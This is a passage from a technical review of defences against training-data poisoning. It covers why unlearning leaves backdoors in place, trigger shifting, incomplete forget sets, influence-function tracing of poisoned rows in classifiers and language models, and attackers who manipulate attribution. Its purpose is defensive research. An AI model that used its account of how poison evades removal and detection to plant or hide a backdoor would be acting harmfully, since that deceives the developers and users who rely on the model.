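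This is strong evidence that the methods leave traces of the noise behind, but weaker evidence about backdoors. The noise has no trigger and causes no target behavior, so a model could keep traces of it and still be safe. Continued training repaired most of the damage from the accuracy-lowering attack but removed none of the noise, which suggests that a method can repair an attack's damage even if it fails to remove the noise. The test also needs a record of the noise, so it cannot show whether a real attacker's poison is gone. A developer could use it to compare unlearning methods before needing one.

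### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why poison is hard to remove. The first is that poisoned examples move the model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method with a tenth of the computing used for training cannot bring the weights all the way back. To test this, they trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on features from ResNet-18, then removed either 384 poisoned images or 384 ordinary ones and retrained. Removing the poisoned images changed the weights far more.

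Distance does not appear to be the whole problem, because more steps did not help every method. They generally helped continued training with noise, but not resetting the last layers. In GPT-2, the extra steps with noise also lowered test accuracy, from 88.5% after three fifths of an epoch to 81.4% after a full one.

The other hypothesis is that poison shifts the weights in a direction orthogonal to any change that clean examples would produce, as described earlier for clean fine-tuning. If this holds in general, no amount of training on the remaining data will undo the shift, and an unlearning method has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

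The experiment behind this hypothesis used linear regression on 10,000 artificial data points, each with 1,000 coordinates, of which only the first 50 carried useful information. After adding 1,000 poisoned points, the team compared the gradients from clean data with the direction that would lead back to the unpoisoned model and found them nearly orthogonal. For comparison, they removed 3,200 ordinary points, a number chosen to shift the model equally far, so the size of the shift could not explain the result.

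This result may not carry over to deep networks or real data. The experiment used a linear model, which has a single best solution, unlike a deep network. The artificial data also has almost no variation in 950 of its 1,000 coordinates, so the poison can shift the model in many directions that clean data would never correct. Real data may have fewer such directions.

The linear experiment also used the accuracy-lowering attack. Continued training mostly repaired the damage from this attack in ResNet-18, although the hypothesis predicts that it should have failed there. In the bug-fixing agents of Zhan and colleagues, clean training weakened the backdoors because the backdoor and clean gradients initially pointed in somewhat opposite directions.

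Orthogonality probably explains some failures, but it cannot explain why gradient ascent and NegGrad+, which do use the poisoned examples, also failed to remove the Disney backdoor from GPT-2.

### Triggers that move to a different answer

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that gradient ascent can also attach the trigger to a new target instead of removing it. They call this trigger shifting, and ordinary measurements can miss it entirely.

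For example, a film-review classifier might have a backdoor that makes it label any review containing the rare string "mn" as positive. Unlearning by gradient ascent makes the "positive" label less likely whenever "mn" appears. Because the only other label is "negative", the classifier learns to give that label to reviews containing "mn", even favorable ones. The attacker can therefore still flip the classifier's answers by adding the string.

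Researchers usually measure attack success rate (ASR) by adding the trigger to negative reviews and counting how many the model classifies as positive. After the shift, that count could be zero, and the test would indicate a perfect repair.

With more than two labels, it is less obvious that the trigger should settle on one of them. The derivative of the loss shows why it tends to. A classifier computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities p. For a poisoned example with target label t,

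```
change in loss per unit of z_t = p_t − 1
change in loss per unit of z_k = p_k        (every other label k)
```

Ascent moves each score in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.90 and the three other labels 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A step of size 1 on the scores lowers the target's score by 0.10 and raises the others by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Of those three, the label that was already ahead gains the most, so its lead over the other two grows with each step. The step doesn't use the text of the review or favor the correct label.

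Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), in which a penalty weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds so that the loss on poisoned examples cannot keep growing. Two other terms preserve accuracy on clean text and keep the weights close to those of a clean base model. To detect shifted triggers, Zhao and colleagues insert the trigger into test texts of every class, including the attacker's target class, and compare the unlearned model's accuracy on these texts with a retrained model's.

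*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) also reports results for RGA. It compares a new method with the strongest earlier one in each of 45 settings, which combine five language models, three classification datasets and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure). RGA was the strongest earlier method in 38 settings, and in 37 of those its accuracy on triggered texts was within about five points of clean retraining. For BERT, a small language model, on film reviews with a rare-word trigger, RGA reached 89.6% and clean retraining 91.2%.

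RGA failed badly in the remaining setting, where Mistral 7B classified news articles and the trigger was a sentence structure. After RGA, the model scored 45.9% on triggered texts, compared with 78.5% after retraining. The new method did hardly better than RGA, at 46.8%.

These experiments also show that a raw flip rate can overstate how much of a backdoor remains. After RGA, BERT still labeled 45.1% of the non-target posts in a hate-speech dataset as the target class when the team rewrote them in the trigger structure. But its accuracy on all the rewritten posts was 74.4%, close to the 74.8% scored by a model that had never seen the poison. The rewriting itself probably makes the posts harder to classify.

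The method of Chapagain and colleagues drops ascent altogether. It makes two copies of each clean text, one with the trigger inserted, and trains the model to treat them alike:

```
loss = error on clean text
     + λ1 · difference in output between the two copies
     + λ2 · difference in internal representation
     + λ3 · distance from the original weights
```

The method uses the model's answer to the clean copy as the reference, so the trigger has no new label to move to. It came closer to retraining than the best earlier method in 30 of the 45 settings. The team used a clustering program to find suspicious groups of training texts and estimated the trigger from those, without giving the method a list of poisoned examples. They did not measure how many poisoned texts the program found, so it is hard to tell whether the failures come from bad detection or bad repair.

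All of this evidence comes from classifiers. In the coding assistant, ascent would make particular insecure programs less likely, but the freed probability could go to secure code, different insecure code or gibberish, and the same argument suggests that nothing would favor secure code. A company that tried ascent should therefore check whether the answers to heron requests are correct, as well as whether the original security hole is gone.

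### When some of the poison stays hidden

When the developer has a complete list of the poisoned examples, other methods try to match the model produced by retraining without them. Goel and colleagues showed that this changes quickly when the list is incomplete. They varied the fraction of manipulated examples that the developer has identified, which they call α, from 10% to 100%.

The researchers used a classic image backdoor. They added a small patch of white pixels to the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and relabeled them as class zero. They then measured how often models correctly labeled new images with the patch. Retraining without the identified images worked when all the poison had been identified (α = 100%). It gave no improvement until at least 80% had been found, and even 80% was not enough to remove the effect, because the 100 poisoned images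 left in the data were enough for the new model to learn the same rule. Continued training and SCRUB also learn from the remaining contaminated data, and did poorly for the same reason.

The coding assistant has the same problem. If the company finds 80% of the 250 poisoned rows, 50 stay in the data. Based on Souly and colleagues' curve for GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is enough for an attack success rate of about 95%. Finding 90% would leave 25 rows and a success rate of about 48%. To get the rate below 5%, the company would have to find about 240 rows, or 96%. These rough figures suggest that an audit can find most of the poison and still leave the backdoor almost intact.

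A few poisoned examples can be enough to keep a backdoor working. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what they call regularity, or how much the corrupted examples have in common. Randomly mislabeled photos have nothing in common, so each one left in the data harms little beyond the model's answer on that photo. Poisoned photos all share the patch and the wrong label, so the model can learn the link between the two from a few of them and apply it to every patched image.

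SSD was the exception in Goel and colleagues' experiments. It restored most of the accuracy on patched images when only 10% of the poison (50 images) had been identified. SSD never trains on the contaminated data, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from the remaining poison. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 for retraining.

However, SSD reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Its results also depended heavily on the choice of c and λ.

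SSD did not work on a different kind of manipulation, in which the team swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The model confused the two classes as much after SSD as before. When SSD computed importance ratios for the patch, a few weights stood out with ratios of around 800. For the swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, so the confusion seems to be spread over many weights that the model also needs for other things.

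SCRUB did well in one case, a medical dataset with two labels, even when little of the poison had been identified. With only two labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one makes it predict the right one. But this is the same mechanism that causes trigger shifting, and it gives the right answer only for images whose true label differs from the attacker's target.

These experiments were easier than some real cases in two ways. The identified images were a random sample of the poison, as they would be if a developer checked random rows by hand. But if an attacker used two triggers and a tip-off exposed only one, the identified examples would contain no information about the other. Goel and colleagues also did not test poison from an attacker who had planned for unlearning.

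### Repair from a few examples

Several newer methods build on SSD's success. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, traced SSD's accuracy losses to bad estimates of importance. SSD divides one estimate of a weight's importance by the estimate for the whole dataset. If the whole-dataset estimate is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs. Potion uses a formula that produces fewer values near zero. It also raises the unlearning strength automatically until the model stops giving the attacker's label to the known poisoned examples.

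In tests where the developer had identified anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them, Potion restored the correct answer on an average of 93.7% of poisoned images, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. Potion lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for SSD.

Potion's good results depend on the share of poison, which was at most 2% of the data in those tests. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested Potion at higher shares as well, alongside a method called CUTS. CUTS needs a few corrupted examples but none of the original training data, so someone who had downloaded a model could use it. It first fine-tunes the model briefly on the corrupted examples, which strengthens the backdoor. The change in the weights shows roughly where the backdoor lies, and CUTS then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table gives accuracy on clean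 CIFAR-10 images, followed by ASR.

| Share of data poisoned | Before repair | Potion | CUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.8%, ASR 100% | 95.3%, ASR 2.3% | 90.8%, ASR 2.1% |
| 10% | 95.6%, ASR 100% | 18.2%, ASR 1.0% | 77.7%, ASR 2.2% |
| 20% | 95.2%, ASR 100% | 12.3%, ASR 83.3% | 88.2%, ASR 2.0% |

Potion works very well at a 2% poison share but makes the model collapse at 10% and 20%. CUTS keeps the attack success rate (ASR) near 2% at all three shares, but it lowers accuracy by 5 to 18 points, with no clear relation to the poison share. On CIFAR-100, Potion does not make the model collapse, and it preserves more accuracy than CUTS at all three shares. Fine-tuning on the remaining data leaves the ASR at 100% in every case.

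REM (Schoepf et al., 2025) lets the model relearn the backdoor from poison left in the remaining data, but tries to control where in the network it is stored. REM adds spare neurons to the model, then uses a stabilized form of gradient ascent to remove the known poison from the original part. Next, it trains the enlarged model on all the data, including the poison. All the known poisoned examples go through the same small group of spare neurons, so the backdoor is easiest to learn there, and hidden poison with the same pattern should end up there too. Finally, REM deletes the spare neurons.

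In one run with half the poison identified, the rate at which the original part of the network gave poisoned images the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes. The main comparison used 1,000 corrupted images and averaged results over three kinds of corruption (random wrong labels, two swapped classes and a patch trigger) and ten values of α. REM corrected 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 64% for gradient ascent, 54% for retraining and 49% for Potion, which failed on the corruptions without a trigger. REM and retraining both had a test accuracy of 90.5%.

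Those figures are for a network half the usual size. In the full-size network, which has more room to memorize bad examples, REM corrected only 65%, though this was still the best result.

RELOAD, from Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, was built for a privacy problem. Companies that promise to delete a user's data have to keep it until they have run the unlearning method. RELOAD avoids this by saving the gradient for the whole dataset at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the remaining data gives the gradient for the deleted part:

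```
gradient(forget set) = gradient(all data) − gradient(remaining data)
```

RELOAD takes one ascent step using this difference, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set, and trains on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, it restored high accuracy on the poisoned images even when the developer had identified only ten. This is a little surprising, because the final training stage includes the 90 that nobody found. They may have done little damage because there were so few of them. On CIFAR-100, an older and slower method called Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD, although it had done poorly in tests by Goel and colleagues.

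So a partly known forget set can be enough to remove a backdoor, at least for image classifiers with simple triggers. But no method has been reliable across different amounts and kinds of poison, and a defender with an incomplete list does not know how much poison there is. None of these experiments with partial lists used a model that writes text, so they are only suggestive for the coding assistant.

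The benchmarks leave out the simpler option of searching the dataset for the trigger. Most of them use a patch that looks the same in every poisoned image, so a developer who looked at 50 such images would notice it and could search for the rest. Similarly, if the company found 50 rows that all contained "blue heron release", a text search would turn up the other 200, and the company could remove all 250 and retrain. The newer methods matter most when no such search is possible, either because the trigger is something like a writing style or because the defender does not have the training data.

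## Can a bad output be traced back to the poisoned data?

Suppose the company has found no poisoned rows, but a customer has reported one insecure answer and the prompt that produced it. If the company could work out which of its 50,000 training rows caused that answer, it would have a forget set and could retrain or unlearn as before. Researchers call this problem training data attribution.

The direct approach would be to delete one row, retrain, check whether the insecure answer has become less likely, and repeat this for every row, which would take 50,000 training runs. An influence function is a formula that estimates the result of each run from the finished model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the idea from statistics to modern machine learning.

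### The influence function

Training looks for the weights at which the average loss over all n rows is lowest. At that point the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one row a little extra weight, ε. The lowest point moves by a small amount Δw, and the gradient must be zero at the new point too, which gives

```
H · Δw + ε · g_train ≈ 0
Δw ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g_train
```

Here g_train is the gradient of the loss on that one row. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Deleting the row is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δw by g_test, the gradient of the loss on the reported answer, gives the estimate:

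```
change in loss on the bad answer ≈ (1/n) · g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train
```

A positive result means deleting the row would make the bad answer less likely. The company would compute this score for every row and look at the rows with the highest scores.

The inverse Hessian matters because the rest of the data constrains some weights more than others. Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training rows. The first weight affects every answer, so the loss curves sharply when it changes (a curvature of 4). The second affects only answers to a rare kind of prompt, and its curvature is 0.1. Suppose also that g_test is (2, 1).

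```
H⁻¹ = [ 0.25   0 ]
      [ 0     10 ]

Ordinary row, g_train = (2, 0):   2 · 0.25 · 2 + 1 · 10 · 0 = 1
Poisoned row, g_train = (0, 1):   2 · 0.25 · 0 + 1 · 10 · 1 = 10
```

Dividing the scores by n gives the estimated rise in loss on the bad answer from deleting each row, which is about 0.01 for the poisoned row and about 0.001 for the ordinary row. Without the inverse Hessian, the scores would be 4 for the ordinary row and 1 for the poisoned one, so the ordinary row would wrongly rank first. Few other rows depend on the second weight, so a single row can change it a lot.

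Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. But the derivation assumes that the model has one best solution and that training can reach it. Logistic regression meets both assumptions, while deep networks usually violate them.

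### Shortcuts for large models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10^18 entries for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product H⁻¹ · g_test in repeated steps, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. They then multiply the result by each row's gradient. The repeated steps are still slow for a large model, so most later methods replace the Hessian with something simpler.

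K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million. EK-FAC corrects this approximation by using the training data to re-estimate how strongly the loss curves along each of its main directions.

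TRAK compresses each row's gradient to a much shorter list of numbers using a random projection. It then treats the network as a linear model of those numbers, so the matrix it has to invert is small. TracIn leaves the Hessian out altogether. It uses checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saved during training, and adds up how well the two gradients agree at each checkpoint t, weighted by the learning rate η:

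```
TracIn score = sum over t of  η(t) · g_test(t) · g_train(t)
```

TracIn has an advantage if a row mattered early in training and its gradient later shrank, but a developer who kept only the final model can't use TracIn.

### Why the plain method misses poison

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting one row and keeping the rest. If 250 rows teach the same backdoor, deleting any one leaves 249 that still teach it. On the curve Souly and colleagues fitted for GPT-3.5 Turbo, going from 250 poisoned rows to 249 in a set of 50,000 would change the attack success rate (ASR) by less than a billionth of a percentage point. A perfectly accurate influence function would therefore give every poisoned row a score close to zero.

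Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, tested this on an image classifier whose training set had 20 poisoned images among roughly 50,000. They ranked all the images by their influence on one triggered output, and only 2 of the 20 appeared in the top 190. That is well above chance, which would usually put none there, but a defender who deleted all 190 images would still leave 18 poisoned ones in the training set.

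Calculating the scores more accurately would not have helped much, because deleting a poisoned image often had almost as little effect as deleting a clean one. The team found this by retraining the classifier without individual images, testing all 20 poisoned ones and some with very high or very low scores. In a similar setup with 50 poisoned images, they could delete a random half of the whole dataset without changing how confidently the model gave the attacker's label.

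To address this, they measured each image's effect in smaller datasets, where fewer poisoned images remain to make up for a missing one. They trained many models on random subsets of different sizes, then used a regression to find which images made the attacker's label more likely. With 20 poisoned images, this method found 58.8% of them on average, and 95.3% of the images it selected were poisoned. It required about 2,500 training runs, but the same models can be reused in later investigations.

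A developer with records of who supplied each row can also apply the method first to suppliers and then to individual rows. In a test with about 307,000 product reviewers, 15 of them malicious, this two-stage version used about 1,600 models and found roughly 60% of the malicious reviewers with almost no false alarms. The ordinary version found none with the same number of models.

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) identified a different problem, which affects the formula itself. They trained a classifier to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photos, then added 150 images of a handwritten zero labeled "airplane". The resulting models classified every new zero as an airplane. Models trained without the added images were close to guessing, so the 150 images were responsible. Yet none of the standard methods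 consistently put them among the five most influential images, and influence functions ranked frog photos highest.

This happens because a model learns a consistent group of examples quickly and then fits them almost perfectly. In the formula for gradient ascent, the loss changes by p − 1 per unit of the correct label's score, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If p is 0.999 for a poisoned example and 0.6 for an ordinary one, this factor is 0.001 in magnitude for the poisoned example and 0.4 for the ordinary one. Other things being equal, the poisoned example's influence score will be 400 times smaller. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

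Their remedy, renormalization, divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts:

```
g_train  →  g_train / |g_train|
```

In the experiment with the zeros, renormalization raised one standard measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times. The best version combined renormalization with a form of TracIn that scores every example at every checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in attacks on image, text and speech models, this version often found all the malicious examples without flagging clean ones.

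Renormalization makes the score less like an estimate of what deleting a single row would do and more like a measure of whether that row pushes the model in the same direction as the bad output. This makes the score better for finding poison, because 250 rows can all push in the same direction even if removing any one of them would not prevent the bad output.

### Delta-Influence

The method with the most complete results for removal starts from one triggered output and looks at how the influence scores change when the defender alters it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, built it on EK-FAC. It works as follows:

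1. Take one image that the model misclassified because of the poison, together with the wrong label.
2. Make several altered copies. Each copy gets a random new label and an ordinary distortion such as blurring, rotation or a change of color.
3. For every training image, compute the influence on the original and on each copy, and subtract the first score from the second.
4. Flag a training image if its influence falls by more than a set threshold for nearly all of the copies.
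5. Retrain without the flagged images.

A poisoned training image supports the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so its influence should fall sharply once the label changes. A clean image's influence may rise or fall, with no clear pattern across the copies. Because one copy is a weak test, the method takes a vote across the copies. If a clean image's influence had an even and independent chance of falling on each of ten copies, it would fall on all ten about once in a thousand times. In practice, results from copies of the same image are not independent, so the vote rules out fewer clean images than this.

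Li and colleagues tested three attacks. The first adds a small patch to the image, and the second adds a barely visible pattern across the whole image. The third is the attack described earlier on one chosen photo, in a version that leaves the training labels correct. In the table, "found" is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged, and "precision" is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

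| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned images | Found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One chosen photo | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Faint pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | One chosen photo | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

With Δ-Influence, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time after retraining in all six cases. Plain EK-FAC achieved this in three. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC found 67.1% of the poisoned images with a precision of 2.8%, which implies that it flagged about 12,000 images, nearly a quarter of the dataset. Δ-Influence flagged about 2,800. About 2,300 of those were clean, but a classifier trained on 50,000 images can lose that many with little effect on accuracy.

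A repair does not always require finding most of the poison. In the attack on one chosen photo, the influence method found only 19.4% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, yet deleting them cut the attack's success rate to zero. When the team deleted the other 80.6% instead, the attack still succeeded every time, so it depended on the few images the method had found. Finding so small a share would not help against the faint pattern, where the team found that nearly all the poisoned images must be deleted.

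Both changes to the copies were necessary. Changing only the label still found most of the poison in the patch and pattern attacks but flagged many more clean images. Distorting only the image missed much of the poison, finding 26.4% of it for the faint pattern on CIFAR-10.

Tracing from a known poisoned training image instead of a triggered output does not always work. In the chosen-photo attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only 8.4% of the poison this way, and the attack survived retraining. The same substitution worked on CIFAR-100. It can also work against patches and patterns, because the trigger looks the same in training and in use.

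All these results come from image classifiers, where it is clear what changing a label means. For the coding assistant, the nearest equivalent would be to replace the insecure program with another answer and reword the request, but the result might depend heavily on which answer the company chose. The team also tuned the threshold on validation data by measuring how well the method detected poison, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do because they would have no labeled poison.

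### Tracing the outputs of language models

Long text outputs are harder to trace than image labels because most of their words have nothing to do with the backdoor and their length affects the size of the gradient. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compared attribution methods on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. The trigger was the string "TY" at the start of a prompt, and the target behavior was an answer with altered sentiment.

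They then ranked the training data by its influence on a triggered answer and counted the poisoned examples in the top 250. With ordinary influence functions, between 4.2% and 5.8% of those examples were poisoned. Random selection would have done about as well, since 5% of the training data was poisoned. Five later methods designed to use less compute or be more stable did barely better.

Their own method, RepT, uses the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each word) instead of its weights. For each example it joins two of these lists into a signature:

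```
signature = [ representation at the last word of the prompt,
              gradient of the loss at the first word of the answer ]
score     = cosine similarity(signature of training example,
                              signature of triggered output)
```

The representation summarizes the prompt just before the model starts to answer, and the gradient describes how that summary would need to change to produce the answer. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of RepT's 250 top-ranked training examples were poisoned. In a related test on finding harmful training data, RepT took about 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model.

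The test was fairly easy, though. All 250 poisoned prompts began with the same string and led to similar answers, so a method that found the training examples most similar to the triggered output would do well even if it didn't measure which examples caused that output. The paper's main experiments do not include deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining, which would have shown whether those examples caused the behavior.

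A year later, the same group at Singapore Management University set a harder test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in a context marked "Review Set" and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of phrase in a context marked "Practice Set" and the right answer. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both the phrase and the "Review Set" context. An attribution method that only matched the phrase would also flag the harmless "Practice Set" examples.

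Simple similarity of representations selected harmless examples containing the phrase about twice as often as random selection did, and its results varied widely between training runs. RepT was not part of this comparison. It also uses the gradient, so it might have done better.

The choice of what to trace mattered as much as the choice of method. The two options were the loss averaged over the whole response and the model's score for the wrong answer letter alone. The researchers measured each ranking by its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one and about 0.10 here for a random order.

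| Method | Tracing the whole response | Tracing the answer letter |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.221 |

The explanation in each poisoned response was correct and only the final letter was wrong, so averaging over the whole response obscured the error. For the coding assistant, the equivalent would be to trace the line with the security hole instead of the whole program, which requires someone to identify that line.

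With the answer letter, about 84% of TracIn's top 500 examples were poisoned. Deleting those 500 and retraining reduced the ASR from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% achieved by deleting exactly the poisoned examples. This is the best evidence so far that attribution can lead to a repair in a language model. The result is a little surprising because about 80 poisoned examples must have stayed in the data, which would have been enough for a working backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A backdoor that depends on both a phrase and a context may take more examples to learn.

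The result partly carried over to other models. The same method's ranking scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor was weaker and had an attack success rate of 49.0%.

These were all fine-tuning sets of about 5,000 examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining in *Under the Influence*, using GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They tested knowledge of grammar and facts rather than backdoors. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical construction, or all the evidence for a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If the model trained on all the data passed a test that the second one failed, the removed sentences were presumably the reason. They then counted how many of the removed sentences were among the ten that each method ranked highest.

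K-FAC was the most consistent method. For the largest model, the share of correct sentences in the top ten ranged from at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars". For facts, no method exceeded 35%. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly and matched the best attribution method on one other construction.

Many of the "wrong" sentences were still related to the question. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. About a fifth were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team suspects that renormalization caused this, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Renormalization was meant to correct the low-loss penalty, but it may cause false alarms in a large and varied corpus.

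A backdoor may be easier to trace than a fact, because its evidence is in a few unusual documents rather than spread through the corpus. But the study suggests that near-perfect rankings on 5,000 examples are a poor guide to how well a defender could rank pretraining data. Scoring the data also takes a lot of computation, and the study used samples of about 5 million sentences. If a defender scored a random tenth of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents, the sample would contain only about 25 of them.

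### False alarms in a large corpus

Even an excellent detector flags mostly clean documents when poison is rare. Suppose a detector flags 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If a share b of the corpus is poisoned, then

```
precision = 0.99 · b / (0.99 · b + 0.01 · (1 − b))
```

In a corpus of a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, the detector flags about 248 poisoned documents and 9,998 clean ones. The table shows the same detector's results for 250 poisoned documents in corpora of different sizes.

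| Documents in corpus | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 48 | 84% |
| 50,000 | 498 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,998 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 10 million | 0.002% |

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as the corpus grows, so the lower rows are the realistic ones for pretraining. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned in a corpus of a million, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4,000 clean documents.

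RepT's results would meet that standard if they held for a million documents. In the weakest of its three backdoor tests, an average of less than one of the 4,750 clean examples ranked in the top 250. At that rate, RepT would flag about 160 clean documents in a million along with the 250 poisoned ones. But a test with 4,750 clean examples gives little evidence about the strangest few hundred documents in a million, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

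How much the false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged documents. Reading 10,000 of them at a minute each would take about 170 hours, which is feasible for a company. If the trigger is a visible phrase, finding a few poisoned documents may be enough to run the text search described earlier. Deleting all the flagged documents unread would remove 1% of the corpus, a small loss if the developer is going to retrain the model anyway. An unlearning method that pushes the model away from flagged data is a worse choice. SCRUB and SSD both reduced accuracy when Li and colleagues applied them to the images that Δ-Influence flagged.

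However, the clean documents an attribution method flags tend to resemble the triggered output, so they are not a random 1%. For the coding assistant, they might be the secure answers to similar requests, and deleting those could make the assistant worse at the task where it had failed.

Tracing more triggered outputs would help separate poisoned documents from clean ones. If a second output wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, independently of the first, requiring both to flag a document would reduce 10,000 false alarms to about 100. In practice the false alarms overlap, so the gain is smaller. When Δ-Influence was tested on a patch attack in one image dataset, its precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) rose from 49.0% with one triggered image to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten.

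### The need for a triggered output

These tracing methods all start from an output that the backdoor produced, and a similar output is not enough. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, when tracing started from a different version of the prompt or a different answer, no ranking scored above 0.309 and most were close to random.

The defender may not have to recognize the output as bad. Hammoudeh and Lowd also proposed searching a batch of outputs for any with an unusually large number of highly influential training examples, since a poisoned prediction depends on a few examples much more strongly than a normal one. A company could search its logs of past requests this way, and finding one triggered output might be enough to remove the backdoor for all requests. The search could also help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary coding mistake. However, it only works if at least one logged request contains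 the trigger.

A dormant backdoor has not yet produced a bad output to trace. An attacker who chose the trigger phrase "blue heron release" has no reason to type it before the attack, and ordinary customers are unlikely to type it by accident. If the trigger is a future date, the logs cannot contain a triggered output until that date arrives.

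## Can an attacker mislead attribution and unlearning?

Most of the poison in the tracing experiments came from attacks that were not designed to mislead attribution. An attacker who expects the company to trace bad outputs can design the poisoned rows to mislead the tracing. An attacker who also trains the model or can ask the company to delete data has more ways to interfere.

### Influence scores from an untrusted trainer

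An influence score depends on the model's weights as well as on the data. Many different sets of weights give almost the same accuracy, but the training examples with the highest influence scores can differ between them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains the model can exploit this. In the paper's setup, the trainer does not tamper with the data or the influence calculation, but looks for a model that is about as accurate as an honestly trained one and gives a chosen training example the top score.

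They tested logistic regression models that classify images using features from ResNet50, a pretrained network. They picked 50 random training images from each of three datasets and tried to make each one rank first.

| Dataset | Honest model's accuracy | Success with at most 3% accuracy loss | Success with no limit on accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% |
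| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% |

Giving the chosen image more weight in training was never enough to move it to first place. Images that already had extreme scores, positive or negative, were the easiest to move. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some datasets contain an example that no logistic regression model can rank first.

A data supplier has the most obvious motive to manipulate influence scores, because some proposals would pay suppliers according to the influence of their data. A supplier could collude with the trainer to raise its share. Someone who wants a biased model could also gain, because some methods for making a model fairer reweight the training data using influence scores from a first model. Multiplying the first model's weights by a constant changes these scores but not the model's predictions. In tests on income, credit and criminal-justice data, this scaling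 changed a standard measure of unfairness in the final model by up to 16%.

Neither experiment hid a backdoor, but a contractor who both trained the coding assistant and supplied the final weights for attribution might use the same freedom to rank clean rows above the poisoned ones. The company could check whether the weights are at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes, but honestly trained deep networks often fail that check too. Retraining the model in-house and computing the scores on that copy would be safer.

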